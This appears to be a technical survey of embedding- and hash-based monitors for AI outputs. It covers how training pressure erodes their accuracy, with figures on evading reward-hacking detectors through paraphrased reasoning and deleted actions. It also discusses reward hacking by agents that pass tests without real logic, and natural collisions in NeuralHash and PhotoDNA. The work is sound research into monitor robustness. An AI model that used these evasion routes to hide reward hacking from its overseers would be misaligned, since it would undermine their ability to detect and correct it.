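# Learned similarity monitors under optimization: collisions, evasions, certificates and monitor size

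## What a similarity monitor is

A similarity monitor is an automatic detector that classifies an AI system's output by its resemblance to other outputs. It converts the output (a paragraph, a picture, the log of a software agent's actions) into a list of numbers, measures where that list lies relative to known examples or to a learned class, and classifies the output accordingly. Online platforms use the technique to catch re-uploads of illegal images. AI developers now apply it to users' prompts, to agents as they work, and to the outputs of models still in training.

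A similarity monitor's scores are a proxy for harmfulness. Some harmful outputs are far from every stored harmful example, and some harmless outputs are close to one. On a fixed set of outputs, anyone with labelled data can measure how often the monitor makes these mistakes. That rate can change when training rewards the system for good scores, because training makes well-scored outputs more common whether or not the scores are correct. How fast the system drifts toward the monitor's mistakes depends a good deal on how the monitor computes its scores.

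### Vectors and distances

The simplest similarity monitors for images use a perceptual hash, a short code meant to be equal or close for pictures that people see as the same. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a toy version that turns the picture grey, lays a five-by-five grid over it, and writes 1 or 0 for each square depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average. Two pictures match if their 25-digit codes differ by less than a set amount. The code describes only the look of the whole image, so, as Ofcom notes, two similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

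A learned encoder, a neural network that assigns each input a vector called its embedding, is meant to do better than this. Text encoders typically produce vectors of 768 to 4,096 numbers. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) gives a standard example: the vectors for "dog" and "cat" are close together and the vector for "car" is farther away, although "cat" and "car" differ by only one letter. For a longer text, the network computes a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and then combines them. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026), a filter for harmful prompts, takes their average.

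An encoder learns where to place the vectors, usually through contrastive training, which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes as pulling the embeddings of similar or paired texts together and pushing those of dissimilar texts apart. The training pairs therefore determine which texts count as similar, both for the encoder and for any monitor built on it.

Two measures of closeness are common. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two vectors, ‖u − v‖. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

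cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Many systems first divide each vector by its length, which puts every embedding on a sphere of radius one. On that sphere, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance determine each other, since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). For example, u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, 0.6) both have length one, their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and their distance is √0.08, or about 0.28.

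The meaning of a cosine score depends on the encoder, so a score of 0.96 does not mean "96% similar", and a threshold tuned for one encoder may not work for another. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six widely used encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, but 17.5% of the pairs passed a threshold of 0.8 with one encoder and 84.5% with another. This is because trained encoders concentrate their vectors in a narrow cone, and its width varies by encoder.

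Monitoring has a worse problem that recalibration cannot fix. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports that texts on the same subject get cosines within a band typically only 0.05 to 0.10 wide, even when they express opposite sentiments. Acceptable and bad outputs often differ in this way, sharing a topic and much of their vocabulary but reaching opposite conclusions.

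### Thresholds and errors

The monitor's operator picks a threshold τ, and the monitor flags anything that scores at least τ. Ahmed and colleagues' filter blocks a prompt when its estimated probability of harm is at least 0.25. Lowering τ to 0.03 blocks more harmful prompts but also more innocent ones, and raising it to 0.50 blocks fewer of both.

Suppose a monitor scores nine outputs. The four bad ones get 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and the five acceptable ones get 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. With the threshold τ = 0.6, the monitor flags three of the four bad outputs, so its miss rate (the share of bad outputs it fails to flag) is 25%. It also flags one of the five acceptable outputs, so its false-positive rate is 20%. Lowering τ to 0.35 reduces the miss rate to zero but doubles the false-positive rate to 40%.

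The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn bad output scores higher than a randomly drawn acceptable one. Here, 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.85. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. Because the AUC's average includes thresholds that no operator would use, studies often also report the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) at a false-positive rate of 5%.

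### Three uses of closeness

The oldest use of a similarity monitor is to flag outputs that lie close to known bad examples. Image hashing works this way, and so does a system that TikTok runs on new videos, described in *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). When a harmful trend appears, moderators or a clustering algorithm pick a few "seed" videos. A new video's score is its highest cosine similarity to any seed, and scores above set thresholds trigger a review or a restriction. On 25 trends that neither system had been trained on, the TikTok system reached an AUC of 0.996, against 0.853 for a conventional classifier. The method is appealing because TikTok can respond to a new trend within a day, without retraining anything.

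One can instead reward closeness to a good example. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a language model on Tibetan tasks, including translation between Tibetan and Chinese. They used a frozen multilingual encoder to embed the model's output and a reference text. The reward was the cosine between the two embeddings, set to zero below a threshold and rescaled to run from 0 to 1 above it. Because the encoder was multilingual, a jumble of Tibetan and Chinese with roughly the right meaning could still score well. Without a further check the model often produced such jumbles, so Zhang and colleagues added a rule that tests which script the output uses.

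These two uses differ in how they treat an output unlike any stored example. A monitor that checks for similarity to bad examples lets the output pass, while one that checks for similarity to good examples gives it no credit. A system optimized to satisfy the first kind of monitor therefore only has to produce outputs far from the bad examples, whereas the second kind requires outputs close to the good ones.

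A third approach is to train the embedding space itself to separate good behaviour from bad. This is useful for monitoring agents because one wrong step among many barely changes the average embedding of a trajectory, the record of an agent's steps through a task. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) found that standard anomaly detectors on averaged off-the-shelf embeddings reached an F1 score of at most 0.69. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct.) An encoder trained to match tasks with suitable plans and to reconstruct the order of the steps reached 0.88 to 0.94 on similar data. It took 32 milliseconds per trajectory, compared with at least 557 for LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score another model's output. The anomalies behind these F1 scores were all synthetic, made by asking a language model to insert bad steps into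 valid trajectories, but the encoder also caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous trajectories from an outside security benchmark.

### Policies, rewards and penalties

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for the system under watch. A language model is a policy, written π: given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible response y. A reward function r(x, y) scores the response, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) states the usual objective, which is to maximize

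E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over the policy's own responses and π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that reference. It is the average logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the probability of the responses the policy now gives, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If a policy comes to answer a prompt always with one response that the reference gave one time in a hundred, it has moved ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, on that prompt. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

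The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for this penalty: a policy that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the reward's errors. A policy can likewise exploit a similarity monitor's errors whenever the monitor's score m(x, y) is used in training. The score may be the reward, as in the Tibetan experiment, or a penalty, so that training maximizes r(x, y) − λ · m(x, y) for some weight λ. Developers may also use it to screen flagged outputs out of the training data. In each case, the policy can get a better result either by behaving better or by moving to outputs that the monitor scores wrongly, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

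### A monitor for reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a good score without doing the intended task. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 331 command-line tasks whose automatic checks an agent can pass by cheating. It contains 3,632 hacks by three leading models that were prompted to look for ways to cheat, and 2,352 honest solutions by agents that were not given that prompt. In the most common kind of hack, the program passes every test without implementing any real logic. The dataset also includes two edited copies of each hack. In the sanitized copy, the agent's remarks are rewritten to remove explicit talk of hacking. The stripped copy contains only the agent's actions and their results.

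In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small similarity monitor on these data. They dropped the 34% of sanitized hacks in which the agent still mentioned its assignment to cheat. The remaining sanitized hacks, the honest solutions, and the runs in which agents received the prompt but did not hack came to 7,114 trajectories. No task appears in both the training and the test data.

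The encoder is a transformer with about 14 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and it trained for 15 hours on a laptop. It maps a trajectory τ to a vector f(τ) of 128 numbers with length one. Each trajectory also carries three yes-or-no labels, R: whether the environment paid out a reward, whether the agent hacked, and whether the agent had received the prompt to hack. For each pair of trajectories in a batch the loss is

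( ‖f(τᵢ) − f(τⱼ)‖ − (2/3) · ‖Rᵢ − Rⱼ‖₁ )²

averaged over all pairs, where ‖Rᵢ − Rⱼ‖₁ is the number of labels on which the two trajectories disagree. Two trajectories with the same labels should thus sit at the same point, and two that disagree on everything should sit at opposite ends of the sphere, at distance 2. A hack has labels (1, 1, 1) and an ordinary honest solution (1, 0, 0), which gives a target distance of 4/3. An agent that received the prompt and solved the task properly anyway has labels (1, 0, 1), and its target distance from a hack is only 2/3. By the end of training, trajectories with matching labels lay about 0.17 apart on average, and hacks and clean trajectories about 1.06.

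A linear probe then scores the trajectory using logistic regression. It computes σ(w·f(τ) + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are fitted to the hack labels. Since every f(τ) has length one, the score depends only on the cosine between the trajectory's vector and the direction w.

On 690 test trajectories, the probe reached an AUC of 0.9467 and detected 83% of hacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. At those rates, false alarms can outnumber detections when hacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 trajectories are hacks, the monitor catches 83 of them and raises 495 false alarms.

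The appeal of a similarity monitor is its low cost. Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that an LLM judge costs about one cent per trajectory and their encoder about a ten-thousandth of a cent, a ratio somewhere between one thousand and one hundred thousand. The estimate favors the encoder because it compares a commercial list price for the judge with only the cost of a laptop's electricity for the encoder.

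The cheaper monitor, a probe, scores higher than the more expensive one, GPT-5.4 as judge, when both are tested on the same 442 trajectories. The headline figures, 0.9467 for the probe and 0.9510 for the judge, come from different test sets. The judge's set leaves out agents that were prompted to hack but did not, because the judge rated most of them as suspicious (median score 0.94, against 0.05 for ordinary honest runs).

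| Detector and test set | AUC | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, all 690 trajectories | 0.9467 | 0.8296 |
| Probe, matched 442 | 0.9650 | 0.9058 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, matched 442 | 0.9510 | 0.7130 |

The AUC gap of 0.014 is not much larger than the sampling error to expect from 442 trajectories. The gap in detection rate is more impressive, but every hack in the matched set comes from an agent that was prompted to cheat, and every clean run comes from an agent that was not. A detector that had only learned to recognize the after-effects of the prompt would do very well on this set, and the encoder's loss trains it to separate exactly those two groups. The lower figure of 0.9467 comes from the set that includes prompted agents that did not hack, so it is probably the better guide to how well the probe recognizes hacking.

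LLM judges in general perform at about this level. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six off-the-shelf language models on 5,021 responses and trajectories from six datasets of reward hacking. The best model had an AUC of 0.962 and a false positive rate of 3.5% at a threshold of 0.5. The weakest had an AUC of 0.817 and a false positive rate of 35% at the same threshold. Four of the stronger models lost between 10.7 and 15.9 percentage points of accuracy on the two datasets of long tool-using trajectories, the kind of material the small encoder handles.

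However, the encoder's accuracy depends mostly on what agents write about their actions, which an agent can change. When Belenky and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning from the test inputs, leaving tool calls and terminal output, the AUC fell to 0.62. A second encoder trained from scratch on such stripped inputs reached only 0.76. The actions contain more evidence than either encoder used, since the LLM judge in the study by Bercovich and colleagues still reached 0.92 on stripped trajectories.

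In a paraphrase test, a language model rewrote the reasoning in 30 hacks that the probe had caught, using neutral technical language and leaving every command unchanged. It made one rewrite per trajectory, with no feedback from the monitor. The probe missed 7 of the 30. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 12% to 41%, but the paraphrases also moved far in the space. The average cosine between a trajectory and its paraphrase was 0.866, which corresponds to a distance of roughly 0.52. That is three times the average distance between two different trajectories with matching labels during training.

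Much smaller changes are enough for someone who knows all the encoder's weights. Belenky and colleagues searched for short token sequences with extreme scores, and changing one token in one of these sequences raised the probe's score from 0.003 to 0.877. This shows how steeply the score can change between neighbouring inputs. It doesn't show that a one-token change can get a hack past the monitor, because the sequence was artificial and the error was a false alarm rather than a missed hack.

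The monitor is more robust to random deletions than to targeted ones. When Belenky and colleagues deleted one action at random from each trajectory in the matched set, the AUC barely changed, from 0.965 to 0.962. When they deleted the action that most influenced the encoder, the AUC fell to 0.916 and the detection rate fell from 0.91 to 0.64. (The judge's detection rate also fell, from 0.71 to 0.60.) A fixed test set measures performance under something like random changes, whereas a policy that trains against the monitor's score is searching for the targeted kind, even if it has to find them by trial and error.

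Belenky and colleagues want a detector that needs this little compute for use in training loops, among other settings. *hacktrace* (2026), which presents a reward-hacking detector based on a coding model's internal activations, concludes from its own training runs that a monitor used as a penalty must keep giving meaningful scores as the policy changes. An AUC on stored trajectories cannot show that a monitor will do this. How long does a monitor that is accurate on fixed data stay accurate once training favours the outputs it gets wrong?

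## Collisions and evasions

A policy can exploit two kinds of error in a similarity monitor. In a collision, the monitor matches two outputs that differ in the respect that matters, such as a harmful plan and a harmless one. In an evasion, it fails to match two outputs that should match, such as a banned picture and a cropped copy of it.

### Definitions

Let f(x) be the hash or embedding of an output x, and let D(x, r) be the distance between f(x) and f(r), where r is a stored reference. The monitor declares a match when D(x, r) ≤ t. (For vectors of length one, a cosine threshold τ is the same rule with t = √(2 − 2τ).) Let O(x) be the true label of x, the one that a careful and fully informed judge would give it. Then x and r are

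- a collision if D(x, r) ≤ t but O(x) ≠ O(r);
- an evasion if D(x, r) > t but O(x) = O(r).

Whether two inputs have the same label depends on the monitor's purpose. A monitor that stores banned pictures should match only copies of those pictures, but one that stores a few examples of a harmful trend should match every video in the trend.

Which error helps a policy depends on what the monitor does with a match.

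| Use of the monitor | Error that lets a bad output pass | Error that penalizes a good output |
|---|---|---|
| Flags closeness to bad examples | Evasion | Collision |
| Rewards closeness to good examples | Collision | Evasion |

The jumbles of Tibetan and Chinese that earned a high reward from a multilingual encoder were collisions with the reference text, while the reworded hacks that Belenky and colleagues' probe missed were evasions. In a learned space that holds both good and bad classes, a bad output on the good side of the boundary is both a collision and an evasion, because it falls inside the good class and outside the bad one.

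Training favours outputs that score well, so the monitor's false alarms may become rarer while its misses become more common. An operator who watches only the number of flags could mistake this for improvement.

### Hard cases

Some pairs of texts are much harder for encoders to distinguish than others. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a deployed monitor that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. The monitor approves any rewrite whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.60. It approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one with a cosine of 0.96 that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in a clinical instruction.

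A stricter threshold would not have helped much. The 56 broken rewrites had cosines from 0.832 to 0.9997, and 15 faithful rewrites had cosines from 0.869 to 0.993. Even with the threshold tuned on the test data, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on broken and faithful rewrites) stayed below 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5.

A one-word edit can reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly every word. In a second set of test pairs, natural reversals and their originals shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary, while full paraphrases and their originals shared about 6%. In all 180 comparisons, the paraphrase moved the embedding farther than the reversal did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. A monitor can therefore easily miss a paraphrase that should match and accept a reversal that should not.

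The encoders do capture some of the difference in meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best of nine encoder configurations separated them with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. But the best threshold shifted with the amount of overlap, so no single threshold worked well for all pairs. These test sets have only ten pairs per condition and one annotator, though *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise concludes that embedding similarity does not capture negation.

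A safe plan and an unsafe one can differ in a single step. In an example from *SafeBranch* (2026), a paper on the safety of robots and other embodied agents, an agent has to clean a dusty electric fan that is running. It is unsafe to wipe the fan with a soaked paper towel without switching it off first. The safe and unsafe plans are identical up to that step. If a plan is represented by the average of its n step embeddings, each of length one, replacing one step moves the average by at most 2/n, which is 0.04 for a plan of 50 steps.

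The distance between a safe record and an unsafe one can be exactly zero. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) studied pairs of agent records with identical messages and an identical final action. The records differ only in the description of the tool the agent calls, which makes the call safe in one and unsafe in the other. A monitor that embeds only messages and actions receives the same input twice, so the pair collides at every threshold. The monitor needs the tool description to separate the pair, but having it may not be enough. Three guard models, which are language models trained to label content safe or unsafe, received the whole record and still ranked the pairs no better than chance, although up to 94% of the pairs could be ranked correctly from the models' internal states.

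Good and bad records are easier to tell apart among ordinary agent records than in closely matched pairs. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) embedded every action and observation with an off-the-shelf text encoder and averaged the vectors. They then classified each new attempt at a task by whether it lay closer to the average of earlier successes or of earlier failures. The AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.90 across nine combinations of benchmark and model. This method had about 33 labelled attempts at the same task to compare with, which most monitors lack, and a successful attempt isn't necessarily a safe one. Still, the result suggests that averaged embeddings generally preserve the difference between good and bad records and lose it in closely matched pairs. Such pairs may be rare in stored data, but training a policy against the monitor creates an incentive to produce them.

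### Why every monitor has collisions

Some collisions are unavoidable because f compresses its input. A hash of b bits has 2^b possible values, so by the pigeonhole principle, at least two of any more than 2^b inputs must share a value. A colour picture of 360 by 360 pixels has about 3.1 million bits, so there are far more such pictures than 96-bit hash values. Most of those pictures are noise, and many are near-copies that ought to match, but an enormous number still look different from one another.

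Real-valued embeddings have the same limit once the monitor has a threshold. Suppose a set of points on the unit sphere in d dimensions are all more than t apart. Balls of radius t/2 around them do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + t/2. Comparing volumes shows that there can be at most (1 + 2/t)^d points. For d = 128 and t = 0.5, the limit is 5^128, or about 2^297, and there are many more possible texts of a hundred words than that.

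The pigeonhole principle does not tell us how soon a collision will turn up. For that, suppose that the b bits of a hash are independent and that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two different inputs then share a hash with probability 2^−b. Among N inputs there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

N(N − 1)/2 · 2^−b ≈ N² / 2^(b+1)

The expected number of colliding pairs reaches one when N is about 1.4 · 2^(b/2). The first collision comes slightly earlier on average, after about 1.25 · 2^(b/2) inputs. These figures are usually rounded to 2^(b/2), which is called the birthday estimate because the same arithmetic explains why 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. For a 96-bit hash, the estimate is 2^48, or about 280 trillion inputs.

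The birthday estimate applies to a match between any two inputs. A policy that needs to collide with a stored good example has a harder task, at least if it searches at random. With a b-bit hash, it needs about 2^b tries to match one particular reference, or about 2^b / M to match any one of M references. Collisions therefore become easier to find as the number of stored references grows.

### Natural collisions in NeuralHash and PhotoDNA

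Deployed hashes fall far short of the ideal. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) tested Apple's NeuralHash and Microsoft's PhotoDNA for natural collisions, in which two inputs share a hash without anyone having modified either to cause it. Deliberate attacks, such as those in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026), are a separate problem. NeuralHash uses a neural network and produces a 96-bit hash. Apple introduced it in 2021 to find known child abuse images in users' photo libraries and withdrew the plan after protests, but the function is still on its devices. PhotoDNA produces a 1,152-bit hash without a neural network, and many technology companies use it to detect such images.

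The main test set was CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also hashed blurred versions of these photographs and a set of images without people. They only needed to be able to run each function, not to know how it works.

They first checked whether each bit of NeuralHash is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On images without people, each of the 96 bits was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time, but on faces, 30 bits fell outside that range. Biased bits make collisions more likely. If bit i is 1 with probability pᵢ, two hashes agree on it with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)², which is 0.5 for an unbiased bit and 0.68 for a bit with pᵢ = 0.8. If the bits are independent, the chance that two faces collide is the product of these probabilities over all 96 bits, and the first collision should come after about 2^43.5 faces, instead of the 2^48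 expected with unbiased bits.

The bits are not independent either. Two independent bits that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 should agree about half the time. On images without people, only 0.22% of pairs of bits agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 14% on faces. This measure is imperfect because uneven bits can agree often without being dependent. For example, two independent bits that are each 1 80% of the time agree 68% of the time. But 2^43.5 already accounts for the unevenness, so any large shortfall from it is evidence of dependence.

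The shortfall was very large. The first two different faces with the same NeuralHash appeared after about 70,000 (2^16.1) photographs. The whole set contained 12 such collisions. Apple told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all their results.

The 12 collisions give an estimate of NeuralHash's effective bits, the length of an ideal hash that would collide equally often. The 202,599 photographs form about 2.05 × 10¹⁰ pairs, so about one pair in 1.7 billion collided. Since 1.7 billion is about 2^30.7, NeuralHash has about 31 effective bits on these faces. The small number of collisions adds limited uncertainty because the estimate depends only on the logarithm of the count. If 12 is a chance draw from a true average between 6 and 21, the estimate is between about 30 and 32 bits. An ideal hash of 30.7 bits would on average have its first collision after about 52,000 inputs,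 which fits the observed 70,000 reasonably well.

NeuralHash also produced unintended evasions, missing many pictures that it should have matched. CelebA contains at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that 64.7% of them did not get the same hash. This rate depends on what one counts as the same picture, since the near-duplicates include photographs with a different colour filter or a very slightly different pose. It also depends on counting only identical hashes as matches. Apple's documents suggest that its system would have accepted near-matches too, which would have caught more duplicates and produced more collisions.

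PhotoDNA hashes are so long that exact matches are rare, so its users set a threshold on the distance between hashes. Microsoft does not disclose its own. Earlier research recommended a threshold between 150 and 175 in Euclidean distance, and claimed that this range gave no false positives and a miss rate below 1%. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found otherwise:

| Function and images | Nominal bits | First collision after | Collisions | Effective bits | Duplicates missed |
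|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, faces | 96 | 2^16.1 | 12 | 30.7 | 64.7% |
| NeuralHash, heavily blurred photographs | 96 | 2^11.6 | 270 | 26.0 | 47.3% |
| PhotoDNA at 150, faces | 1,152 | 2^17 | 1 | 34.2 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA at 175, faces | 1,152 | 2^14.6 | 32 | 29.2 | 17.8% |

PhotoDNA's hash is twelve times as long as NeuralHash's, but at a threshold of 175 it has fewer effective bits. (The figure for a threshold of 150 rests on a single collision, so it is much less certain than the others.)

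Whether these rates contradict the official ones depends on whether errors are counted per comparison or per picture. The European Commission has put PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. At a threshold of 150, about one pair of faces in 20 billion collided, which is not far off. But a monitor compares each new picture with its whole list of references, so a tiny error rate per comparison can become a serious one per picture. With 30.7 effective bits and a list of one million faces, about one unrelated face in 1,700 would match something on the list.

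Neither function produced any collisions among the images without people. A test of this size would probably produce none for any hash with more than about 35 effective bits, so this result does not show that NeuralHash has anything like 96. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reports a larger search, which hashed 1.43 million pictures from ImageNet, a varied collection of photographs, and found two natural collisions: a nail with a ski, and a hatchet with a nematode worm. The same calculation gives about 39 effective bits. Roboflow concluded that NeuralHash performed better than expected. NeuralHash has many more effective bits on varied photographs than on faces, but still fewer than half of its nominal 96.

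A monitor's resistance to accidental collisions therefore depends on how widely it spreads the inputs that occur in practice, and the nominal length of its hash or embedding is a poor guide to this. Faces are alike, so their hashes are close together. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that error rates may be somewhat lower on real illegal material, because celebrity portraits are more alike than most photographs of people.

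If a policy works on one kind of task, its outputs probably resemble CelebA more than ImageNet, because they are all similar in subject, format and style. Developers should therefore measure a monitor's effective bits on that policy's own outputs, and repeat the measurement as training changes them. The result only describes collisions that happen by chance, and a policy that trains against the monitor's scores may find them sooner.

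### Trading one error for the other

For a fixed encoder, changing the threshold t can only trade missed matches for false ones, or the reverse. Raising it keeps every existing match and adds new ones, some correct and some false. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel raised PhotoDNA's threshold from 150 to 175, it matched 294 more pairs of duplicates and 31 more pairs of different faces. An operator might want the higher threshold to catch more cropped copies, because Steinebach (2024) found that PhotoDNA is robust to lossy compression but performs poorly on cropped images.

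A cryptographic hash is at the far end of this trade-off. Changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output, so collisions are extremely hard to find, but any trivial edit is an evasion. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, make this comparison for semantic caches, which save computing power by reusing a stored answer when a new question's embedding is close to an old one's. They also prove a simple bound that holds for any encoder. If a stored answer is right for a share p of questions and the cache returns it for a share h, then at least 1 − p/h of those matches are wrong. For example, if an answer is right for 2% of questions but the cache returns it for 3%, at least a third of its matches are wrong.

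Making the encoder more invariant, so that it ignores more kinds of change, can also reduce evasions. However, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this can increase collisions in image classifiers. Their "sensitivity" errors, in which a small change to a picture alters the classifier's output but not the true label, correspond to evasions. Their "invariance" errors, in which a small change alters the true label but not the output, correspond to collisions.

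The usual defence against sensitivity errors is to train the classifier to keep the same output under every change up to some size ε. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters the true label of a picture x. If ε is larger than ε*, the training makes the classifier mislabel that altered picture. If ε is smaller, the classifier may still make errors on larger changes that preserve the true label. This dilemma would disappear if the distance used to measure changes were perfectly aligned with the labels, meaning that every picture with the same label as x was closer to x than any picture with a different label. But with such a distance, one could label every picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Similarly, a distance that gave a similarity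 monitor no collisions and no evasions would already be enough to classify harm perfectly.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They altered digits so that no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and asked 40 people to label the results. An automatic method changed people's labels for 37% of the images, and editing by hand changed them for 88%. On the automatically altered images whose label had changed, an ordinary classifier agreed with people 51% of the time, while five classifiers built for robustness agreed only 8% to 27% of the time. Another classifier was proven to keep at least 87% accuracy under any change of this size, but it agreed with people on 12% of the images edited by hand. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that the changes did not affect the label.

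Later work found the problem in natural photographs too. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) used a classifier's gradients to gradually turn a picture of a goose into one that looks like a terrier, while the classifier remained highly confident that it showed a goose. Classifiers trained for robustness were also insensitive to changes far larger than those used in their training.

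All of these experiments concern a classifier's decisions, so they apply most directly to monitors that put a probe on top of an embedding. The evidence is less clear for monitors that compare embedding vectors. Tramèr and colleagues mention earlier work that found the opposite effect in internal representations. In robust models, it is harder to find two pictures with different labels and nearly the same representation. Robust training might therefore reduce collisions between embeddings even while it adds invariance errors to the classifier's decisions.

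The trade-off is also less strict when developers can change the encoder's training data. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a digit classifier on both kinds of altered image at once. The classifier got 79% of the sensitivity tests and 71% of the invariance tests right. Training against sensitivity errors alone gave 89% and 58%, and ordinary training gave 0% and 80%.

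Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, got a better result with text. They first trained BERT, a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, to give the same answer when synonyms replaced words. Synonym attacks then succeeded 11% of the time instead of 36%, but attacks that swapped in an antonym without changing the answer, when it should have changed, rose from 56% to 63%. They then tried a contrastive loss that pulls a sentence toward its synonym versions and pushes it away from its antonym versions. With this loss, synonym attacks succeeded 26% of the time and antonym attacks 34%, both less often than with ordinary training. However, the tests used the same kinds of word swap as the training, and a policy can change its outputs in many other ways.

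## How to measure optimization pressure

How long a monitor stays accurate depends on how strongly training selects for its verdicts. There are three ways to measure this pressure: the number of outputs the monitor has scored, the kind of feedback the optimizer gets, and the distance the policy has moved from its starting point, in nats of KL divergence. These measures do not always match. For example, someone with the monitor's weights can find an output it misjudges without changing any policy.

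### Access to the monitor

Access to the monitor's gradients is the most informative, because they show how every small change to the input affects the score. Access to the score alone is less informative, and a yes-or-no answer is less informative still, since it carries at most one bit. If training receives no answer at all, the monitor doesn't influence it, but the monitor's errors can still become more common if the task reward makes bad outputs more common.

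Reinforcement learning usually trains a policy without using the monitor's gradients. The update multiplies the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities by the reward and treats the source of the reward as a black box. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) therefore class a trained policy as a black-box attack, which needs only reward queries, and text optimized through the reward model's gradients as a white-box attack. Screening gives a policy even less information about the monitor, because a flag only removes the output from the training data.

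### The first unflagged bad output

Suppose that a fraction q of the starting policy's outputs is bad and that the monitor misses a fraction m of those. An output is then both bad and unflagged with probability qm. If the outputs are independent, the first such output comes on average after

1/(qm) samples

With q = 1% and m = 5%, the first unflagged bad output appears after an average of 1/0.0005 = 2,000 samples. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained on 256 outputs per step, a common batch size in such experiments. At that batch size, 2,000 samples take about 8 steps. The chance of at least one unflagged bad output is 63% after 2,000 samples and 95% after 5,990, or about 23 steps. A run of 400 steps, the length they used for their coding tasks, would contain about 51 unflagged bad outputs even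 if training never made them more common.

The same fraction gives a minimum distance in nats. Let S be the set of unflagged bad outputs, and let π_S be the reference policy restricted to S, so that π_ref(y) = qm · π_S(y) for every y in S. For a policy π that produces only outputs in S,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(π ‖ π_S) + ln(1/(qm)) ≥ ln(1/(qm))

because a KL divergence is never negative. In the example the minimum is ln 2,000, or about 7.6 nats. A policy reaches it exactly when it keeps the relative frequencies of the outputs in S and drops everything else.

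A policy that gives such outputs only some of the time needs to move much less. For a share s, the minimum distance is s · ln(s/(qm)) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − qm)), or 3.1 nats for half of all outputs and 0.44 nats for one in ten. Cutting the monitor's miss rate tenfold makes the first miss take ten times as long to appear, but adds only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the distance for a policy that always gives such outputs.

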